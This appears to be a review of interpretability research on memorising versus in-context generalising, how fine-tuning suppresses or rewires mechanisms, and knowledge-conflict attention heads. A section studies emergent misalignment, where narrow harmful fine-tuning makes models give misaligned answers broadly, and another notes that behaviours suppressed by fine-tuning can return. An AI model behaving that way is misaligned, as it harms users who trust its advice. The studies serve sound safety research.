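The theory assumes that the MLP recalls the label from the query while the attention layer copies it from the prompt, and that their logits add up. It describes the attention part with two strengths: m, for how sharply it attends to the matching item, and w, for how strongly it passes on the label. Early in training, they grow at these rates:

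rate of change of w = (c/N) × (e^m − kw)

rate of change of m = (c/N) × we^m

N is the number of items in the prompt, and k is a factor between 0 and 1 that also depends on what the MLP has memorised. The two parts are linked mainly through c, the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label, which starts at one half and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises. The more memorising has reduced the loss, the more slowly the copying circuit grows, so the two parts can compete without sharing any weights.

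Suppose, as an invented example, that the copying circuit would take 1,000 units of time to form if nothing were memorised, and that c falls exponentially. Slower memorising lets the copying circuit grow more. We can express this growth as the time the circuit would take to make the same progress at full speed.

| Progress possible before everything is memorised | When the copying circuit forms |
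|---|---|
| 800 | Never |
| 1,010 | After about 4,660 |
| 1,250 | After about 2,010 |
| 5,000 | After about 1,120 |

The circuit forms late only within a narrow range, so most runs close to the threshold should either learn to copy fairly soon or never learn. The time the circuit takes to form also depends exponentially on the starting value of m, so small random differences can decide whether a run learns to copy. Nguyen and Reddy confirmed this split in about 250 runs with K close to the threshold.

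Their most impressive test is of how the threshold depends on prompt length, N. They trained MLPs alone and found that the time needed to memorise K items grew roughly as K to the power 0.7. According to the equations, the copying circuit's formation time is proportional to N. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold that grows as N to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. They measured an exponent of 1.41 in the transformer. Doubling the prompt length therefore makes the threshold about 2.7 times higher.

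The MLPs could also memorise every dataset between 500 and 50,000 items, so a lack of capacity can't explain a threshold near 10,000. The theory still allows capacity to matter in other networks. If an MLP can never finish memorising, c never reaches zero, and the copying circuit eventually forms, however slowly it grows.

Once copying works, it slows memorising in turn, to about e^(−w) of its earlier speed, which is less than 1% when w = 5. In the simplified model, copying later fades only if training penalises the weights behind it. As the MLP gradually memorises the labels, copying reduces the loss by less and less, until the reduction no longer outweighs the penalty. Nguyen and Reddy saw this in their experiments only when they penalised the attention weights more heavily than the MLP weights.

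### One threshold for speed and one for capacity

Gibson and colleagues, working with Markov chains, found evidence for a race at some numbers of chains and for a capacity limit at others. They first traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average.

The transition rule uses a form of induction head that averages over all the states that have followed the current one in the prompt. The transition lookup works differently:

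1. The first attention layer and the first MLP turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector.
2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole prompt. The result, a *task vector*, identifies the chain.
3. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state and produces the probabilities stored for that chain.

The first MLP is essential because the vector has to represent the two states jointly. If the vector were a sum of separate parts for each state, the average would contain only the frequencies of the individual states.

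Gibson and colleagues tested the lookup circuit by activation patching. They gave the network a sequence from one chain but replaced its task vector with one from another chain. The network then predicted the next state with the second chain's probabilities. This is good evidence that the later layers use the task vector to select a stored table.

The threshold at about 94 chains depends on whether the transition rule or the frequency lookup forms first. Memorising takes longer with more chains, while the transition rule takes about the same time to form however many there are. At exactly 94 chains, 64 runs that differed only in their random seed again split into two groups. The transition rule formed early in one group and not at all in the other.

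Two interventions each changed how fast one of the competing mechanisms was learned. Reducing the training signal for attention to the previous state, without changing what the network computed, delayed the transition rule and roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that produced the sequence made memorising easier and raised the threshold about tenfold. The first result is cleaner evidence for a race because the network's architecture and capacity stayed the same, whereas supplying the chain's identity changes the task as well as the speed.

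The transition rule forms suddenly for much the same reason as the induction head in Reddy's network, because attention to the previous state and matching on it are of little use without each other. Using a simplified transformer trained on an unlimited supply of chains, Gibson and colleagues also found that two weak statistical regularities in the sequences start the process. They push both the attention and the matching in the right direction until the two start to reinforce each other. One regularity is that a chain is slightly more likely than usual to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. As the researchers' theory had predicted, removing this regularity made attention to the previous state grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

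Above the first threshold, the transition rule wins the race but the lookup still has a lower training loss, so it eventually takes over. The wait before the network does better on its training chains than the rule allows grows roughly as

waiting time ∝ (7,000 − number of chains)⁻²

By this law, the wait is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000 as with 1,000. At 7,000 it would be infinite. A second estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorise, puts this limit at about 5,000. The two figures roughly agree, but both depend on extending a fitted curve.

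The researchers suggest that the limit comes from the network's capacity to turn task vectors into stored tables. They tested this in a reduced model with only the lookup circuit. Removing one hidden layer from the second MLP lowered the limit about tenfold, and enlarging the task vector raised it steeply, while the depth of the first MLP hardly mattered. These results show what limits the reduced model and make the same cause likely, though not certain, in the full transformer.

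The same circuit design can also generalise. When the reduced model had enough training chains and a task vector of about 100 numbers or more, one for each transition probability, it learned to read the probabilities from the prompt and apply them to new chains without an induction head. Finding a task vector in a network therefore doesn't show that the network is memorising.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

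Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict the outputs of trained transformers without looking at their weights. They used three problems: linear regression, labelling items, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. In each, they compared the network with a memorising predictor M and a generalising predictor G, and modelled its output as a mixture:

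output = p × M + (1 − p) × G

The share p is the probability that an ideal learner would assign to the memorising strategy after the training so far. A strategy is more probable if it fits the training data better and less probable if it is more complex. The advantage of a better fit grows with more training. The theory assumes that networks favour simple solutions and that their loss falls as a power law with more data.

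The tradeoff between fit and complexity explains the effects of both the number of tasks and the length of training. Memorising more tasks requires a more complex strategy, which favours generalising. But the memorising strategy fits the training tasks better, and this matters more as training continues, so a network can generalise first and memorise later.

The theory predicts that the time before memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that storing 100 tasks adds 100 units of complexity and lowers the loss by 0.1 per training sequence. After 1,000 sequences, the total reduction in loss outweighs the added complexity, and memorising takes over. Storing 200 tasks adds 200 units, but the two predictors also become more alike as tasks are added, so the reduction per sequence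 might fall to 0.08. Memorising would then take over only after 2,500 sequences.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three free parameters and report that the theory predicts the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions they had not used for fitting. This strongly supports the mixture as a description of behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens inside the network, because a single mechanism could also produce outputs between M and G.

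### Generalising as unfinished memorising

Turnbull and Simon question whether the switch needs two competing mechanisms. They studied kernel machines, whose features stay fixed during training, so they can't build an induction head or a task vector. On the regression problem, a kernel machine still generalised first, and their theory predicts that it will memorise the tasks if it gets enough data.

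Their explanation starts by writing the memorising predictor as a sum of polynomial terms. The degree of a term is the number of values from the prompt that it multiplies together. Kernel machines of the kind they studied learn terms of low degree first. After the terms of degree one and three, the prediction is approximately

prediction ≈ μ·x + d/(L + d + 1) × (Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ − (L/d)μ)·x

where μ is the average training task. The first part always predicts from the average task. The second part corrects this towards the slopes that the prompt suggests, whether or not they belong to a training task. If μ is zero, the formula recovers on average a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true slopes. This is 50% for five examples and four slopes, but 96% for 96 examples and three slopes. So with long prompts, the unfinished memorising predictor is close to ridge regression.

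Terms of higher degree move the prediction towards the stored tasks. They depend on finer details of the training tasks' distribution, such as skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). The generalising predictor doesn't use these details, because a normal distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance. The memorising predictor does use them, because a finite sample of tasks differs from a normal distribution by chance. These differences shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks halves them. On this account, task diversity matters mainly because it makes the training tasks look more like the distribution they came from.

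Turnbull and Simon's kernel experiments were too small to reach the memorising phase, leaving them with only theoretical curves for it, so they also trained two-layer networks with a frozen, random first layer. With eight tasks, the error on new tasks fell after roughly 100,000 to a million training prompts and began to rise again after about ten million. Another run used only four tasks with three slopes each, chosen so that the tasks averaged zero and varied equally in every direction. The network generalised almost perfectly and had not memorised the tasks after nearly a billion prompts. This was a single run, but it shows that a network can generalise from very few tasks if they are suitably spread out.

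They then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, which do learn features. Every transformer trained on 256 tasks with eight slopes each, and every set of tasks had a mean of zero and the same variance in all directions. Only the finer statistics differed:

| Training tasks | When the transformer memorised |
|---|---|
| Random draws from a normal distribution | Earliest |
| Symmetric set with kurtosis reduced to 30% of its starting value | Later |
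| Symmetric set with almost no kurtosis | Not within the 300,000 training steps |

All the transformers first approached the generalising predictor. The number of tasks was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference in timing. Symmetric sets have no skewness, so they differ from random draws in both skewness and kurtosis. Comparing the two symmetric sets is more informative because they differ mainly in kurtosis.

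Turnbull and Simon conclude that what matters is how closely the tasks resemble a normal distribution, not how many there are. This is well supported for the timing of memorising in this problem. The number of tasks still matters in practice, because it largely determines the resemblance when tasks are drawn at random. The theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed points, and has no direct equivalent yet for Markov chains or language.

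Other solvable models of regression leave out memorising. For example, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, work out the exact course of training for a single layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax. Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention can't represent the memorising predictor, so it can't show a later switch to memorising.

### Where the explanations disagree

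In all four explanations, more tasks favour generalising, but the explanations differ on what determines whether a network memorises or generalises and on what happens if training never stops.

| Explanation | What decides whether a network generalises | Outcome of unlimited training |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Whether the general circuit forms before memorising has removed the loss | Generalising fades if a penalty on weights acts against it |
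| Race and capacity | The race at first, then whether the network can store all the tasks | Memorising takes over, but only below the capacity limit |
| Fit and complexity | Whether the better fit of memorising outweighs its complexity | Memorising takes over, after a wait that grows faster than the number of tasks |
| Unfinished memorising | Which statistics of the tasks the network has learned so far | Memorising takes over, later if the tasks resemble a normal distribution |

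Some of these differences come from the problems studied. In the task with labelled items, copying and recall can both reach almost zero loss, so without a penalty on weights the network has no pressure to switch from one to the other. In regression, the memorising predictor has a lower loss than the generalising one, which is consistent with Turnbull and Simon's transformers memorising without any weight decay.

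The split between random seeds favours a race. Transformers near the threshold ended in two different states depending on their starting weights, which kernel regression can't do because it has only one solution for a given set of training prompts. The theory of fit and complexity also doesn't easily explain why the intervention that slowed the transition rule doubled the threshold. The intervention left the two strategies' best possible fit unchanged and gave no obvious reason for their complexity to change. Refitting the three parameters might accommodate the new threshold, but the theory would not have predicted it.

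The result of the kurtosis experiment is harder to explain by the number of tasks alone. A race between memorising and generalising could explain it if tasks with lower kurtosis are slower to memorise, but Nguyen and Reddy's equations have no term for this. They would need one that measures how much the network can gain by telling these particular tasks apart.

It is less clear whether networks trained on Markov chains have a true capacity limit. The training time needed to memorise might grow faster than the number of tasks, or it might become infinite at 7,000 chains, and the two can look alike over the range that researchers can train. Only a capacity limit would mean that networks never memorise more chains than that, however long they train.

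Given the kernel result, generalising first and memorising later is not enough evidence that a network contains two competing circuits, just as a late rise in test accuracy is not enough in grokking. The kernel result does not undermine the evidence from inside particular transformers, where exchanging task vectors changed which chain the network predicted from, and swapping layers in the label experiments located the change of strategy in the first layer. A theory of which function a network learns first does not explain either of these findings, but it is compatible with both, because a transformer may use circuits to compute the successive terms.

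Turnbull and Simon measured only their transformers' errors, so their experiment can't show whether memorising built a new circuit or refined the one that had generalised. Patching the regression transformers before and after the switch could help distinguish these possibilities. Slowing one part of the network while keeping the task statistics fixed would test whether a race also affects when the switch happens.

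## Does fine-tuning remove a mechanism or change which one runs?

Most of the networks described so far learned from one kind of data throughout. Language models usually go through at least two stages of training. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large collection of text, then *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, usually with smaller weight updates. If a behaviour disappears during fine-tuning, the mechanism behind it may be gone or only suppressed. A suppressed mechanism could return after a small further change to the weights, which matters if developers fine-tuned the model to stop it from doing something harmful.

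### A wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained a small transformer on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, so that they would know exactly what it could do before fine-tuning. One task was to count how often a given letter, such as a or b, appeared in the string. They then fine-tuned the network to count only b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting a, as before, and adding 1.

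What the network learned depended on its pretraining. If only 0.1% of the counting questions had been about b, the fine-tuned network usually used the shortcut, so it was accurate only on strings with the one-letter difference. If b had been more common, the network learned to count b directly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings lacked that difference.

Networks that took the shortcut quickly became worse at counting a. The researchers used three tests to find out whether the old ability was still there:

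- They trained a linear readout to find the number of a's in the network's internal vectors after each layer. In most settings, it worked about as well as in the pretrained network.
- They searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of a. With the smaller of two learning rates, which set the size of the weight updates, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new one.
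- They trained the network to count a again. This took about 3,000 updates if the network had seen little of b in pretraining, and 100 to 1,000 if it had seen more. A comparison network that had been pretrained to count b needed about 4,500 updates to learn a, and a larger learning rate.

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added a small change, which they call a *wrapper*, on top of the original mechanism. The best evidence for this comes from removing neurons, because deleting a few neurons is very unlikely to create a counting mechanism. The speed of relearning is weaker evidence in the first case, since 3,000 updates is not much less than 4,500.

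The shortcut requires the number of a's, so fine-tuning would favor keeping the mechanism that counts them. The researchers also ran a version without this complication. They used a compiler called Tracr to write the counting program into a transformer's weights, then fine-tuned the network on strings with no fixed difference between the letters. The network's attention stayed on a with the smaller learning rate, but the attention pattern changed with the larger one.

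A test with short children's stories came closer to ordinary language. Jain and colleagues pretrained models to write stories with certain features, then fine-tuned them in several ways to avoid plot twists. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained both models to write twists:

| Updates | Model fine-tuned to avoid twists | Model pretrained without twists |
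|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike at first, but the one that had once written twists relearned them faster. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. The training loss also supports the finding of faster relearning, as it fell within 30 to 300 updates to a level that the control models never reached.

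### Reliance on the prompt rises, then falls

*Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on examples of instructions with suitable answers. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that it makes models rely more on the prompt only at first, even though many of the examples include a passage that the model needs for its answer. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). During training, they repeatedly tested the models on prompts that contradicted parametric knowledge, the facts a model has stored in its weights.

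The tests used altered biographies of 500 real people, 400 questions about invented world events, and instructions to end a famous quotation with the wrong word. Counterfactual accuracy was the share of answers that contained what the prompt asked for and not what the model had learned in pretraining. As Llama2-7B was fine-tuned on TULU, its counterfactual accuracy rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. On the invented events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Scores on standard benchmarks, including one for reading comprehension, kept improving long after the decline began.

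Goyal and colleagues ruled out several explanations with experiments on Llama2-7B, mostly using Alpaca:

- The model might have learned new facts that conflicted with the tests. The researchers removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals, but accuracy on false capitals still rose and fell.
- There might have been too few examples with a passage. They kept only those with one, about 30% of the data, and the decline remained.
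- The model might not have known which source to use. They told it to answer only from the passage, which did not prevent the decline either.

Removing the 25% of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the passage nearly eliminated the decline. A model that has memorized which country Lionel Messi plays for can answer that question without using an overview of his career. Such an example includes a correct passage but also rewards recall.

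The researchers explain the timing with a one-layer transformer. Its input is a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The attention weights determine how much the context and the subject each contribute to the logits. At first, the examples that need the context have the highest loss, so training on them shifts attention towards the context. Once the model gets these right, the examples with known answers have more influence and shift attention back towards the subject.

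An example with invented numbers shows how the direction can reverse. Suppose that a share s of the attention goes to the context and the rest to the subject, and that the right answer has one competitor with a logit of 0. In examples that need the context, the context adds 10s to the logit of the right answer. In examples with a known answer, the context adds 4s and the stored fact adds 6(1 − s). The push is the rate at which the log-probability of the right answer improves as s changes:

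| Attention on context | Push towards context from examples that need it | Push away from context from examples with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.19 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.067 | 0.013 |
| 80% | 0.003 | 0.024 |

With equal numbers of both kinds of example, the pushes balance when 63% of the attention is on the context. Very small updates would take the model to that point and leave it there, while a large update could push attention past it, and attention would then fall back. Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal happens over two updates at a suitable learning rate. This shows that the reversal is possible, but not why it takes hundreds of updates in a real model. They also show that, during fine-tuning, the model can memorise answers that it at first had to read from the context. Those examples then start to favour recall as well, which would gradually lower the balance point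 and may help explain the slower reversal.

The remedies had limited benefits. With added examples containing deliberately false passages, equal to 10% of Alpaca, the model followed altered biographies more often. But it did not get better at following the instructions about quotations, and its reading comprehension score fell from 76% to 62%. Training only the matrices that set the attention weights helped with the invented events but not with the biographies or quotations.

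*Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, also found that the training examples affect how much a model relies on its prompt. Models tuned on examples with context relied more on the prompt and less on stored knowledge than models tuned without it. Goyal and colleagues saw reliance on the prompt decline during training even when every example had a passage. These results are compatible, because a model tuned with passages can rely on its prompt less than it did earlier in training and still more than a model tuned without them.

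These accuracy figures do not show whether fine-tuning damaged the ability to use the prompt. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that it did not. In their experiments, the loss appeared when they applied the chat template, which marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to give the user's text less weight because few examples in the three tuning datasets depended on the user's context. They also marked the context-dependent training examples with a special token, and models trained this way used the context more when the prompt included that token. If the format of a prompt can change how much a model uses its context, much of the underlying mechanism probably survives fine-tuning.

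### The same heads with different strengths

A comparison of attention heads gives more direct evidence. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They gave each model a false statement, such as that Messi plays basketball, and recorded how often it repeated the false answer:

| Model | False sentence, pretrained | False sentence, tuned | False passage, pretrained | False passage, tuned |
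|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models were much less likely to accept a false claim stated on its own, but most of this resistance disappeared when the claim came with several sentences of invented evidence. Instruction tuning had therefore not removed their ability to answer from the prompt.

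Pandere and colleagues next estimated how much each head moved the model between the prompt's answer and the stored one. Of the ten most influential heads in each pretrained model, eight or nine were also in the tuned model's top ten. Suppressing five heads that favoured the prompt made the pretrained models follow it 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while suppressing random heads in similar layers had almost no effect. Suppressing the same heads had a smaller effect in the tuned models, which rarely followed the prompt even with all heads active. They conclude that tuning changed the strength of existing heads without replacing them.

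The evidence that the connections stay the same is weaker. The researchers compared the 50 most important connections before and after tuning, and divided the number of connections in both lists by the number in either. This overlap was 61% for Llama, 54% for Gemma and 39% for Qwen. For the top 1,000 connections, it ranged from 35% to 47%. Some of the difference may be noise, because repeated circuit extractions from one Pythia model also selected different connections. The researchers tested the tuned models without a chat template, so the results may not describe these models in normal use.

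*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also concludes that training after pretraining tunes an existing mechanism, in that case one that routes cues from the prompt. Pandere and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fine-tuning strengthened a model's entity-tracking circuit instead of replacing it.

### Narrow data, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a behaviour appear far beyond the kind of examples the model was trained on. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one kind of harmful example, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the discovery was published found it highly unexpected. The model could fit the training data equally well by learning only to give bad medical advice, so both a narrow and a broad solution are available.

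The broad solution can come from a very small change. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen matrix. The simplest correction has rank 1, meaning it is the product of a column u and a row vᵀ. It adds a multiple of u to the output, in proportion to the input's component along v. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced a simplified case of emergent misalignment with rank-1 corrections in only nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They also found that models trained on different harmful data had similar internal directions associated with the misbehaviour.

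In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether the same attention heads were responsible for misalignment in different fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. On 168 prompts about other topics, the models gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time, as judged by another language model.

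For each copy, the researchers ranked 368 heads by how far the fine-tuned head's output moved the original model in the direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model while it generated answers:

| Harmful training data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
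|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained as coherent as before. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving the heads' outputs from one copy to another recovered 59% to 119% of the effect that the second copy's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

This suggests that training on each of the three datasets changed a part of the model that affects its answers on many subjects. But the replacement test used only nine prompts. All three copies also started from the same model, so these heads may simply be the easiest ones for LoRA to use. The results also don't explain why training favoured the broad solution.

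Circuit efficiency, or how large a logit a circuit produces for a given weight norm, is a possible explanation. A model with the broad solution gives harmful advice on any subject. A model with the narrow solution must also recognise medical questions and limit the change to them, which may require larger weights. However, a pretrained model probably recognises medical questions already, so the narrow solution may not need much larger weights. The efficiency of each solution depends on what the model learned in pretraining, unlike in modular addition.

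To compare them directly, a researcher needs a model with the narrow solution as well. One way to train it is to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects:

loss = error on harmful medical examples + β × change in answers to other questions

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If the broad solution is more efficient, it should reach the same error on the medical examples with a smaller change to the weights. Researchers can test stability by adding random noise to each correction and measuring how quickly the error rises. If the narrow model shifts to the broad solution when training continues without the penalty, the medical examples alone favour the broad solution. Haseeb and Tahir's experiments don't allow these comparisons, because all three of their harmful models had learned the broad solution.

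### When the circuit itself changes

All fine-tuning changes weights, so the claim that it "only reweights" must refer to larger units such as heads or circuits. Even then, the answer can depend on how researchers decide which units belong to a circuit. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that fine-tuning reorganises connections to form a new circuit. It compares the highest-scoring 5% of connections before training with the highest-scoring 5% after. Most of the added and deleted connections are in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly change. A connection counts as new even if its score only rose from just below the cut-off to just above it, so some of the new circuit may be old connections that became stronger. Pandere and colleagues summarise the study's arithmetic results as showing that the important components stay the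 same while the connections between them shift.

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) argues that such shifts matter when choosing which parts of a model to train. On four tasks with Mistral-7B, circuits found by a method that predicts the effect of training matched the fully fine-tuned model's circuits better than circuits located before fine-tuning did.

Fine-tuning can also concentrate a behaviour in a much smaller part of the network. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits found after ordinary LoRA training were about half the size of those in the untouched model. A training procedure that alternates between removing connections and adjusting the weights produced circuits on average 7.4 times smaller than those found by the same search with the weights frozen. This does not prove that the unused connections lost their function, since they may remain as spare copies.

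Evidence that fine-tuning removes a mechanism is harder to find, because a behavioural test can't distinguish removal from suppression. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) lists earlier reports that fine-tuning strengthened a circuit, added a wrapper around an ability or bypassed one without deleting it. The clearest signs of damage come from Jain and colleagues' own networks. With the larger learning rate and little pretraining on b, the number of a's became harder to read from the internal vectors, so the old mechanism had at least partly broken down. An ability is therefore more likely to survive fine-tuning when the updates are small and the fine-tuning data still use it.

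Ungrokking, in which a network loses a general rule after further training on too little data, may remove the mechanism more completely. Jain and colleagues' relearning test could check this. If an ungrokked network retrained on the full table recovered the rule much faster than a new network learned it, part of the general circuit must have survived.

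## When the prompt contradicts what a model remembers, what decides the answer?

Fine-tuning can change how often a model follows its prompt, but even with fixed weights, a model may answer one question from the prompt and the next from memory. To study this, researchers state a false fact in the prompt and then ask about it, so that copying from the prompt and recalling from the weights give different answers.

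In the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the last words repeat the start of the previous sentence, so an induction head can copy "Google" from there, while recall favours "Apple". Earlier research suggests that recall takes two steps: MLPs at the subject ("iPhone") first add related facts to the internal vector there, then attention heads in later layers move the relevant fact to the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

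In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested 10,000 prompts of this form on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They repeated the main experiments on Pythia-6.9B. They took the facts from CounterFact, a dataset that gives a true and a false ending for each statement. GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of the prompts, and Pythia did so in 70%.

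They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal vectors into provisional logits, to trace where each answer became strong in GPT-2 small. In the early layers, the true answer was strongest at the subject, and the false answer was strongest where it appeared in the prompt. The first MLP raised the true answer's average logit at the second mention of the subject from 0.9 to 1.93. In later layers, the logits of both answers rose at the last position from below 1 to about 15. The false answer's logit exceeded the true answer's there only after the fifth layer, and the attention layers contributed more to this lead than the MLPs did.

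### Heads that suppress copying

A few of the 144 heads accounted for much of the difference between the two answers. Several heads in the later layers attended to "Google" and raised its logit. Two others, in the last two layers, supplied 70% of the heads' total contribution in the opposite direction. These two also attended mainly to "Google", but they lowered its logit and did little to raise that of "Apple", so they helped the true answer mostly by suppressing the false one. When the researchers disabled both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.1% to 0.65%.

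Ortu and colleagues then strengthened the same two heads by multiplying the attention weight from the last position to the false answer by five. True answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, the same change to one attention weight in each of three heads raised them from 30% to 50%. They chose the factor of five from four candidates because it produced the most true answers, so these are best-case figures.

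Stronger suppression can change the answer without improving recall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying adds 5 to the logit of "Google", the two heads subtract 1 from it, recall adds 3 to the logit of "Apple", and no other tokens matter. "Google" then has a logit of 4 and a probability of 73%. If the suppression becomes five times as strong, the logit of "Google" falls to 0 and the probability of "Apple" rises to 95%. In a model that had never learned who developed the iPhone, the same change would leave both names at 0, making them equally likely.

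### Does the result hold for other models and prompts?

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated Ortu and colleagues' experiments and found a fault in the original data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only facts that the model got right when the prompt contained no false sentence, but GPT-2 small got 5,179 of its 10,000 facts right and Pythia 9,137. Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again, and the main results held for both models. A few heads still dominated, and those that favoured the true answer still did so by suppressing the false one.

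The results were much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. One head clearly favoured copying, but many heads contributed to favouring the true answer. Disabling the copying head or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. About half of each answer's logit appeared in the last layer alone, which the researchers could not explain. Either Llama uses more heads for this task, or the logit lens fails to identify the important ones.

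The difference in methods probably explains part of the difference in results. Pandere and colleagues suppressed five heads at a time and had a large effect on three pretrained models, including a smaller Llama. Dotsinski and colleagues changed only one or two heads, so their small effect does not show that Llama 3.1 8B lacks specialised heads.

They also found that a model could copy the true answer from some prompts without remembering anything. More than half of the prompts for GPT-2 small concerned vehicles or computers, and most of these were about which company made a product. The product's name often started with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". When the researchers strengthened the two suppressing heads, true answers outnumbered false ones for vehicles, computers and telecommunications, but not for any other subject.

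The form of the prompt mattered as well. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the word "Redefine", and in another test they turned the repeated sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?". The table shows how often GPT-2 small gave the true answer, leaving out prompts on which it gave neither of the two:

| Prompt | True answers, model unchanged | True answers, two heads strengthened |
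|---|---|---|
| "Review", repeated sentence | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Redefine", repeated sentence | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Validate", repeated sentence | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine", question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question worked about as well as changing the heads, probably because the question doesn't repeat the words that came before the false answer. But the 94% figure is misleading because it leaves out about 1,400 of the 4,329 question prompts, on which the model with strengthened heads gave neither answer. Counting those, it gave the true answer 64% of the time. This fits the invented example, in which suppressing the copied answer helps only if the model can recall another answer.

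### Do heads have fixed roles?

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) found some attention heads that promoted the answer in the prompt and others that promoted the answer the model remembered. Zhuoran Jin and colleagues (2024) also distinguished context heads from memory heads, and shifted a model's preference between the two sources by removing some of them. If each head always promoted the same source, researchers could control a model's answers by adjusting one group.

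These early studies did not fully agree. Yu and colleagues found more heads that favoured memory, including some in early layers, but struggled to increase the number of true answers by strengthening attention. Ortu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the wording of the prompts, the range of topics, or their own more targeted change, which altered attention to a single token.

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), Li, Chen and Tong report heads that contribute to both parametric and contextual knowledge at once, disputing the idea that each component serves only one source. They also show how standard training encourages such heads to form. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), the 2025 work also found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of changing several heads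 do not always add up. Adjusting one head may therefore push a model towards memory on some prompts and towards the context on others.

The two suppressing heads in GPT-2 small suggest one way a head could change roles. Earlier work had found that they generally suppress copying. When the prompt contains a false answer, suppressing it favours memory, so the heads look like memory heads. If the prompt instead said that Apple developed the iPhone, the same operation would lower the logit of the true answer. This is an inference from how the heads work, and it may not explain every change of role that Li and colleagues observed.

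Differences between models, tasks and methods also make the head studies hard to compare. A head's direct effect on the logits, its effect when disabled and its effect when strengthened are separate measurements, and a head can score high on one and low on another. There is good evidence that some heads strongly influence the outcome, but much weaker evidence that a head keeps the same role across different prompts.

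### Is there a single control?

A model might also have one internal signal that selects between the prompt and memory, regardless of which heads then carry out the choice. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), Minder and colleagues looked for such a signal using pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair contain the same question and the same false statement, such as "The capital of France is London." One instructs the model to use only the context, and the other instructs it to use its prior knowledge. The right answer is "London" for the first and "Paris" for the second, so differences between the two runs should come from the instruction.

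They report that a single subspace of the internal vectors controls the choice. A subspace is a limited set of directions in which a vector can vary. If this subspace does control the choice, changing only the vector's component in those directions should switch the answer from "London" to "Paris" and leave the rest of the computation mostly unchanged.

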